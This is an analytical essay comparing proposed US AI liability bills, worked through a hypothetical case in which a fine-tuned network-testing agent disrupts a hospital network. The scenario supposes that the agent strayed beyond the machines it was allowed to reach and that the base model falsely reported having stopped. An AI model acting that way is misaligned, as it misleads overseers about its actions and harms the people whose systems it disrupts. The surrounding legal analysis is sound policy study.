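In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, with a different compute threshold. A company that fine-tuned one of the largest models would have become the developer of the result only if it used at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duties would have extended to the modified copy. The hospital licensee would have needed 1,500 times as much compute to cross the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

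The ARCH Act partly addresses that objection. A small company doesn't become liable by making a dangerous model from released weights, but the original developer is liable for that model. If somebody trains an equally dangerous small model from scratch, the Act doesn't apply to anyone.

### When does the licensee's work excuse the developer?

The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification". The modification must be a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use, and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Training a general model to probe networks probably changes its function, but the licence in the hospital case authorised modifications, so the developer probably couldn't use this excuse.

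Victims suing the developer have to show that the base model was already defective when the developer released it. They will fail if the danger came entirely from the licensee's training.

The definition matters more for companies further down the chain, because a deployer that makes a substantial modification is liable as if it were a developer. If the customer retrained the agent to attack networks instead of testing them, and nobody upstream had allowed or expected this, the customer would be liable as a developer. It would not be if it had only adjusted the settings as the licence permitted. Clear permission to modify can therefore protect those who receive it.

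Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a developer can avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving both that someone substantially altered its model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and prompting don't count as substantial alterations. Neither does any change the developer knew, or should have known, its release would enable.

An open-weight developer could rarely use this exception, because releasing a model's weights enables almost any fine-tuning. A closed developer might have a stronger claim to it if a thief stole and changed its weights, since it never released them.

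A developer that fails to prove the exception counts as a manufacturer, but victims still have to show that the model was defective and that the developer's own conduct helped cause the harm. Under the bill, a court should consider, among other things, whether the safeguards could withstand fine-tuning, whether the developer tested this before releasing weights, and whether it documented known limitations in a form that downstream companies could use.

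A developer that knew its base model misreported its own actions and told nobody would do badly on that last point. It would also have to keep its test results for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against it. This would weaken the incentive to leave results unrecorded, although a developer could still choose not to run the test.

Under the ARCH Act, the licensee's changes matter much less. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer is strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of them or any model derived from them. The Act also counts a base model's developer as part of the chain when someone distils a new model from it.

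The five-year rule fits awkwardly with the Act's general rule, which makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, with no time limit or foreseeability requirement. If the five-year rule replaces the general rule for open weights, the Act treats open developers more leniently than closed ones. If it adds to the general rule, the time limit has very little effect, because the general rule would still apply after five years.

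### What would the victims have to prove?

Under the AI LEAD Act, victims must prove their case on the balance of probabilities. For a design claim, they ordinarily must also show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. They don't have to show this if the developer's design was manifestly unreasonable.

Two provisions make the victims' case easier to prove. A model's "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so the developer couldn't argue that nobody designed the base model to report actions it hadn't taken. A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself, if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind and this one wasn't caused solely by something else. Like the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan proposes, this inference is less helpful for showing whether the fault was in the base model.

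As written, the AI LEAD Act might not give the hospital the right to sue over its own $60 million in losses. The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, which seems to cover those losses as well as the patients' $40 million. But the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and elsewhere the bill distinguishes individuals from corporations. The sponsors presumably didn't mean to exclude businesses, since the headings refer to "harm to business or consumer".

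Victims have less to prove under the ARCH Act, but only if the harm is catastrophic. It must involve at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- property damage of more than $1 billion within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The hospital's case probably depends on whether it counts as critical infrastructure, because $100 million is far below the property threshold. The Act uses a federal definition that covers systems vital to the whole country, then adds assets whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's economy, security, safety or public health. The only major trauma centre in a rural state might qualify, but one of a dozen hospitals in a large city probably wouldn't.

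Deaths and injuries can also add up across accidents. Suppose the agent injures 50 patients in March and the same developer's models injure another 450 people elsewhere by December. The March patients could then have a claim that they lacked at first, if courts treat licensees' modified versions as models that the developer "developed or controlled". Adding up injuries makes some sense as a measure of how dangerous a developer's work is, but it would be hard to explain to a patient in April that their claim could depend on whether other people are injured later.

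### Who covers the licensee's unpaid share?

The licensee has only $20 million, so the rules on shared liability could matter as much as the rules on fault. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer and a deployer that both contributed to the harm may be "jointly and severally liable", which conflicts with the Act's limit on each one's liability to the portion it caused.

The victims can recover all their losses from the developer if "jointly and severally" has its ordinary meaning, but only half if the developer owes just its own portion, as in the earlier 70/30 example. Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes joint and several liability without the limit to each party's portion, which suggests the ordinary meaning. A court would probably give more weight to the bill's text.

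The AI LEAD Act might also make the customer pay damages in the licensee's place. If a developer isn't in the lawsuit because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may be liable to the same extent the developer would have been. An innocent deployer can have the case against it dismissed only if the developer is in the lawsuit and can pay the likely judgment.

These provisions refer to "the developer", as if every product had only one. In the hospital case, the original company can pay and the licensee can't. The customer would argue that it should be dismissed from the suit because the original company is a solvent developer, while the victims would argue that the customer must stand in for the licensee, which built the agent.

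Under the same rule, a licensee that deploys a modified foreign model, such as a Chinese open-weight model, could be liable for defects in the original if American courts couldn't reach its developer. The bill requires foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits, but that doesn't guarantee that they will pay a judgment. Licensees would therefore have a reason to prefer base models from companies with American assets, regardless of which models were safer.

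The AI LEAD Act is weaker on indemnities than the Future of Life Institute's bills. It bans contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. An indemnity like the one in Llama's licence arguably does neither, because victims keep their claim, so it would probably still be allowed.

The product liability bill voids any promise by a party in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer. If the licensee is also a frontier developer, the larger company couldn't validly promise to cover it, even though a company with $20 million might want that help. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by voiding only promises from companies that aren't frontier developers.

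### Bills aimed at agents

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the federal hacking law. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley gives an example close to the hospital case, saying that if an AI product crashes "a hospital ER", the people who made it should be responsible.

A bill proposed by US senators would set separate liability tests for operators and developers of AI agents, according to 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators propose AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks"). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal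 and civil liability.

Roll Call describes the standard for developers as "reckless design". Recklessness is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable precautions, because it usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The patients would much prefer the version 葉 describes, which Stanciuc's account also supports.

The licensee faces liability on either account if it left the agent unconfined. It built the agent to probe networks, so it can't claim it didn't know what the agent could do. The customer is probably not liable if it followed the instructions.

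The original developer would argue that it made a model, not an agent, and that the model was poor at testing networks anyway. That argument would be weaker if the developer had tested how well a fine-tuned version could hack. A developer that skipped the test might still lose, because the standard also covers what it should have known.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The patients therefore wouldn't need to show that anyone had skipped a worthwhile test.

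Trahan's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, describes the aim as holding developers accountable for harms caused by "their agents". In the hospital case, how much the patients can recover depends on whose agent it is. If it is only the licensee's, they have a strong claim against a company that can't pay in full. If it is also the original developer's, they can recover everything the law allows.

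By contrast, the RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect qualifying developers from state-law claims over errors when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve clients. It would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. The bill probably would not cover the hospital accident unless the customer's network testers counted as learned professionals, but it could matter a lot if a licensee had built a diagnostic tool for doctors.

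### How the hospital case comes out

The table below gives the developer's final cost under the three texts compared earlier, assuming that the customer wasn't at fault and that no other creditors claim the licensee's $20 million. It also assumes that each company owes only its own portion under the AI LEAD Act, and that the product liability bill imposes full joint and several liability. The middle column uses the 70/30 split.

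| | A fault in the base model contributed | Only the missing scaffolding rule was to blame | What decides between the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | $12 million or $30 million | $0 | Whether the hospital, as an organisation, can sue |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | $20 million or $80 million | Probably $0 | Whether the state's product law covers the hospital's financial losses |
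| ARCH Act | $0 or $100 million | $0 or $100 million | Whether disrupting this hospital counts as a catastrophe |

In the second row, each figure is what the developer still bears after it recovers the licensee's $20 million.

The outcomes differ most when the licensee alone made the mistake. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer owes nothing, and the victims have to seek compensation from the licensee and perhaps the customer. Under the ARCH Act, the developer could owe $100 million because the licensee forgot to write a rule, as long as an accident of this kind was foreseeable. The developer couldn't use the Act or an indemnity to recover any of that money from the licensee, although other state law might allow a claim.

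If the hospital doesn't count as critical infrastructure and too few people are hurt, the victims have no claim under the ARCH Act. They can still bring ordinary claims, including against the licensee, because the Act leaves other law in place and exempts the licensee only from the strict liability that the Act itself creates.

The outcome under the product liability bill is less predictable when the missing rule is the only problem. A court must consider whether the model came with clear operating limits and whether people could realistically stop it. Victims could argue that the developer should have given licensees better tools for confining agents, but they would have to show that those tools would have prevented the accident. That is difficult if the licensee forgot to set a limit.

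### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by 3 November 2026, when Americans elected a new Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, Hawley will need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it as a bipartisan bill, because Durbin didn't run for re-election. Hawley and Murphy had introduced their hacking bill by 1 October 2026 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It faces the same deadline, but both senators' terms run into the next Congress, so they could reintroduce it together. Trahan released the CLAIM Act only as a discussion draft, so it would still need to be formally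 introduced.

The Future of Life Institute's bills have no force until a state adopts one, and most state legislatures begin their sessions in January. Congress could limit or override such state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, also combines a duty of care with limits on state regulation, but Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the act would still let states give people greater protection.

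The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections, so both it and the ARCH Act could probably apply in the same state. The AI LEAD Act would also cover accidents that happened before Congress passed it, provided the victims sued after it passed and within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill covers models released before it takes effect, but only for harm that occurs afterwards. If the hospital accident had happened this autumn and both bills became law next year, the patients could still sue under the AI LEAD Act, but not under a state law based on the institute's model bill.

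## Where should the cost of downstream harm fall?

The developer would owe anywhere from nothing to $100 million for the hospital accident, depending on which of the proposed American laws applied. The proposals differ so much partly because people want different things from liability. Some care most about compensating victims and others about preventing future accidents, and a rule that achieves one of these goals can fail at the other.

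Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of causing the $100 million accident, for an expected loss of $2 million. The developer can reduce that risk by 0.8 percentage points for $0.3 million, by testing how its model behaves after fine-tuning and fixing the problems it finds. The licensee can reduce it by another 0.7 points for $0.5 million, by building controls that keep the agent on the right machines. These precautions reduce the expected loss by $0.8 million and $0.7 million, so both are worth their cost. If both companies act, the total cost is $1.3 million, made up of $0.5 million in expected harm and $0.8 million in precautions.

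But each company considers only its own savings. The developer acts if it would save more than $0.3 million, and the licensee acts if it would save more than $0.5 million.

| Who pays for the accident | Developer saves by acting | Licensee saves by acting | Who acts | Expected harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | $0.8 million | $0 | Developer | $1.5 million |
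| Fixed equal split, if both can pay | $0.4 million | $0.35 million | Developer | $1.5 million |
| Licensee pays everything, if it can | $0 | $0.7 million | Licensee | $1.8 million |
| Licensee is liable for everything but has $20 million | $0 | $0.14 million | Nobody | $2 million |
| Fixed 70/30 split, each owes only its share | $0.24 million | $0.14 million | Nobody | $2 million |
| Fixed 70/30 split, joint and several | $0.64 million | $0.14 million | Developer | $1.5 million |

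If the developer always pays for downstream harm, the licensee has no reason to prevent it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw on the economist Steven Shavell for the general point that a party that bears none of the cost of harm spends too little on precautions.

No fixed split of the loss gets both companies to act. The developer will act only if it bears at least 37.5% of the loss (0.3/0.8), and the licensee only if it bears at least about 71% (0.5/0.7). Those shares add up to about 109%.

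### Making the developer pay

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The developer is a strong candidate on both counts because it knows the base model best and is the only one of the two companies that can pay $100 million. Its precautions may also protect more people. If ten licensees build similar agents, one $0.3 million round of testing by the developer could prevent $8 million in expected losses, while each licensee would have to pay for its own controls. Gabriel Weil argues in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that liability naturally grows with the danger a company creates.

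The main objection to holding the developer liable is that it would pay for mistakes it had no realistic way to prevent. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that gets a copy of a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for a wrong diagnosis unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. He thinks the courts would be right, because developers might otherwise stop supplying models for valuable uses.

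He adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that the risk is hard to insure. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), which Ramakrishnan cites, California's Supreme Court had a similar worry about ordinary components. It doubted that a manufacturer could insure against unknown hazards in every product that people might use with its own.

His university can presumably compensate the patient, though. The hospital licensee can't, so victims will bear most of the losses if the rule spares the developer.

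### Making the licensee pay

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whom Ramakrishnan cites, argues that liability should arise from specific products built for particular customers, not from base models. The hospital licensee chose to build a network-testing agent and decided how to confine it. Williams and colleagues note that the risks a downstream company introduces may be easier to foresee, especially if its changes concern a single field.

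*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, would start even further downstream, by presuming that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce unless the provider was clearly responsible. It accepts that providers can do more than users to make a model safer, but argues that many of their precautions would also block useful work. In the hospital case, the customer that ran the agent would be presumed liable.

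Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, offers a legal framework for holding modifiers responsible. Zhang objects that existing liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, and calls it "capability reconfiguration" instead. On this view, fine-tuning changes a model's behavioural limits, its risks and the settings it suits, and does more than call on abilities that the model already had. The framework has five elements:

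- Responsibility depends on a party's ability to control the model.
- The duty of care changes as the work proceeds and covers the whole fine-tuning lifecycle.
- Training data has its own liability rules.
- An objective standard determines whether an expansion of capability was foreseeable.
- Companies must disclose risks and keep records.

Under an objective standard, a court would ask what a reasonable company in the hospital licensee's position would have foreseen. The licensee couldn't excuse itself by saying it never imagined the agent disrupting a live network.

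Zhang identifies four kinds of risk that fine-tuning creates: biases that build on each other, capabilities that spill over into other tasks, models that don't suit where they are used, and liability split among several companies. Zhang thinks the EU's rules on substantial modification are moving towards this approach, while China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for it but no specific way to attribute responsibility.

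The framework is right to treat fine-tuning as more than ordinary use, but "reconfiguration" overstates the change in some cases, because fine-tuning often draws out abilities that the developer's training created. The framework also addresses fine-tuning, whereas the hospital accident may have come from a rule missing from the scaffolding. Finally, a rule on attribution can't ensure that the licensee is able to pay.

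### Dividing the cost by control

Another approach makes each party answer for the decisions it controls. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, applies this to open-weight models. Model developers control training, testing and release. Sites that host the weights control what they show about a file's origin and which security checks they run. Product builders decide what an agent can reach and when it needs human approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

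Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the work into five layers, from choosing the training goal to supervising the system after release. He compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The developer doesn't choose which side comes up, but it designs the die, so it should answer for the kinds of harm it could have expected from that design. If a downstream company strips the safeguards from a model it accesses through an API, Hilbert would shift responsibility towards that company or its users.

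This works well when one decision caused the accident. The developer would pay if the base model's false reports caused it, and the licensee would pay if the missing rule did. But suppose the agent entered the hospital's network because the rule was missing, then stayed there because it falsely reported that it had stopped. Both failures contributed to the same losses. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care without settling how to divide the fault. Hilbert's answer is joint and several liability when nobody can separate the contributions.

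Juries may also put some of the blame on the victim or the user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in accidents involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked the participants to divide it again. Some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on the method of counting.

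If jurors in the hospital case moved ten points of fault onto the hospital, the hospital would lose $6 million of its $60 million claim in a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault. It would lose the whole claim in a state that bars any victim who was partly at fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would help victims collect when jurors shift blame to a user with little money, but it wouldn't restore what victims lose because of their own share of fault. The experiment treated the deployer as a single company, so we can't tell from it how jurors would divide fault between a developer and its licensee.

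### How negligence and contracts change the incentives

A negligence rule avoids the problem with fixed splits because a careful company owes nothing. If the developer has done its testing, a licensee that carelessly omits controls owes the full $100 million for any accident they would have prevented. Installing the controls saves the licensee at least $0.7 million on average, which is more than they cost. The developer has the same incentive to test, so both companies take precautions.

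That result depends on courts judging care correctly and on the licensee being able to pay. With $20 million in assets, the licensee still saves only $0.14 million. Even if a court held it liable for every accident that followed its carelessness, including those the carelessness didn't cause, it would save only $0.24 million. A negligence rule also leaves victims uncompensated if both companies were careful and an accident happens anyway, a remaining risk of 0.5%.

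A contract can sometimes get the licensee to install controls when its own exposure to liability doesn't. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, the licensee's controls are worth $0.7 million to the developer. The developer could pay the licensee $0.5 million to install them and still come out ahead, or refuse to supply the model without them. Either option is realistic only in a negotiated licence.

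Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* gives contracts a much larger role. It imagines AI systems negotiating separate terms for each business customer, with a florist getting more generous protection than a hospital. Participating AI companies would receive a shield against tort claims. One reader objected that this misses the central problem of what a careless developer owes an injured stranger who has no contract with it. The contracting parties could agree to set aside money for strangers, but the hospital's patients would have no say in how much.

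### Insurance and pooled funds

Compulsory insurance could fix the licensee's incentives as well as pay the victims. Suppose the licensee is liable for everything, the developer takes no precautions, and the law requires $100 million of cover. Leaving aside overheads and profit, an insurer would charge $2 million without the licensee's controls and $1.3 million with them. The licensee would then spend $0.5 million on controls to save $0.7 million in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check the controls and lowers the premium for them, because with a flat premium the licensee would save nothing by installing them.

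The licensee wouldn't buy that much cover voluntarily. Without insurance it can lose only its own $20 million, so its expected loss is $0.4 million, and a $2 million premium would mostly protect other people.

The licensee's existing insurance may not cover the harm. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Some specialist insurers do cover AI failures, so coverage depends on what the licensee has bought. Large companies can also pay for losses themselves. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud providers routinely promise to cover customers' losses from low-risk uses, often out of their own funds.

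*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for whoever deploys an agent could deter companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A law that requires insurance may therefore act as a ban on uses that insurers refuse to cover. That could be reasonable for an agent that attacks live hospital networks, but it would be a serious loss if the law blocked a useful agent merely because insurers lack the data to assess it.

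Pooled funds spread the cost across an industry. Hilbert describes two American examples, a compensation fund paid for by a tax on every vaccine dose and an insurance pool that nuclear operators pay into. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar AI fund could pay the hospital's patients without waiting for experts to trace the fault. Hilbert sees such funds as an addition to fault-based liability.

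A fund with equal fees would do little to prevent accidents, however. Suppose 1,000 similar licensees contribute to a fund that covers the $80 million that each couldn't pay if it caused an accident. If one licensee installs its controls, the fund's expected costs fall by $560,000, but that licensee's own fee falls by only $560. To encourage precautions, the fund would have to charge careful companies less or recover money from careless ones.

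### Would developer liability end open releases?

An open-weight developer can't easily pass on the cost of liability, because it charges nothing for the weights. If it had to pay for every accident, it would expect to pay $1.2 million for each licensee like the one in the example, even after taking its own precautions, and $120 million for a hundred of them. It would make sense for the developer to stop publishing weights, since a developer that sells access through its own servers could raise its prices or turn away risky customers.

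a16z fears this outcome, and also expects heavy liability to leave the market to a few companies that can afford the lawsuits. It wants each defendant to owe only its own share of the damages, which would leave a bankrupt licensee's debts with the victims. The firm invests in AI startups and gives no estimate of how many open releases liability would prevent, but the concern isn't just self-interest. Ramakrishnan notes that open weights let outside researchers examine how models work and may reduce the power of the largest companies, and little of that benefit goes to the developer.

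The concern is most serious under a rule that makes developers pay even if they were careful. Under negligence, a developer that tested its model properly and published the results would owe nothing in the example, no matter how many people downloaded the model. It would still face legal costs and some risk that a court ruled wrongly. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need to limit the duty of care to protect useful releases, but he calls it "indefensible" to say developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse or modification.

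Some releases may also be too dangerous to encourage. The dri.es essay firmly supports open weights, but would let a government block a release that made mass-casualty harm much easier, if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A later lawsuit may be of little use if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay.

### Rules before lawsuits

The best argument for adding regulation to liability is that a regulator could require the licensee to adopt the $0.5 million controls, whether or not the licensee could pay for an accident. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with the risks of modified models.

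| Approach | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream companies | Registration, testing, safeguards and incident reports | There are thousands of them, and many are small or know little about the base model |
| Regulate the original developers | Tests of likely modifications, customer checks and monitoring of fine-tuning through an API | Developers can't predict every change, and many of these measures are impractical for open weights |
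| Clarify tort law or issue voluntary guidance | Little or nothing before an accident | Companies may not change what they do |

Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance, which could later help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. They say that any regulation of the original developers should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would impose duties on downstream companies only if modified models kept causing enough harm to justify them. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

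If those duties became necessary, they would apply only to companies that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to think the change created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the developer, heavy use of computing power, and a large gain in a dangerous capability.

The hospital licensee could well be covered because its model became much better at probing networks. The amount of computing it used wouldn't be enough on its own. Williams and colleagues suggest that the threshold for modifications might start at 10% of the threshold for regulating original models. If the threshold for original models were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for modifications would be 10²⁴ FLOP, and the licensee used a fiftieth of that.

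A covered company would have to register and show either that its changes hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk. One way to deal with the risk is to confine the model to a restricted environment, the precaution the hospital licensee may have missed. But the company would have to judge for itself whether its changes were dangerous enough to be covered, and a small company might decide that a regulator was unlikely to notice it.

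### Should the owner pay?

Making the owner liable would be simpler for victims if they could look up who the owner is. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or companies. The owner also often profits from the system and can control what happens to it. New York's liability rule for car owners is a precedent.

However, a register of owners might list both the developer and the licensee in the hospital case, one for the base weights and the other for the changes. Ownership is also easy to transfer. Suppose only the owner of the base model could be liable, and the developer transferred the weights to a subsidiary with $1 million in assets while the same people kept training and releasing the model. The developer's $0.3 million of testing would then save the subsidiary $8,000 on average, so neither company would have a financial reason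 to pay for it.

Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole in regulation, in which a developer sets up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the parent to do. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic authority over the development or deployment. A court could similarly look past ownership and ask who decided to train, release, modify or use the model. If the developer skipped a worthwhile test and then sold the model, the sale wouldn't excuse the decision to skip the test. A licence clause that gives the licensee ownership of its modifications also shouldn't make the licensee responsible for a fault that was already in the base model.

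Ownership is more useful for assigning duties that need a named party, such as keeping records and holding insurance. If the owner's insurer had to pay victims first and could then reclaim the money from the careless company, the hospital wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault.
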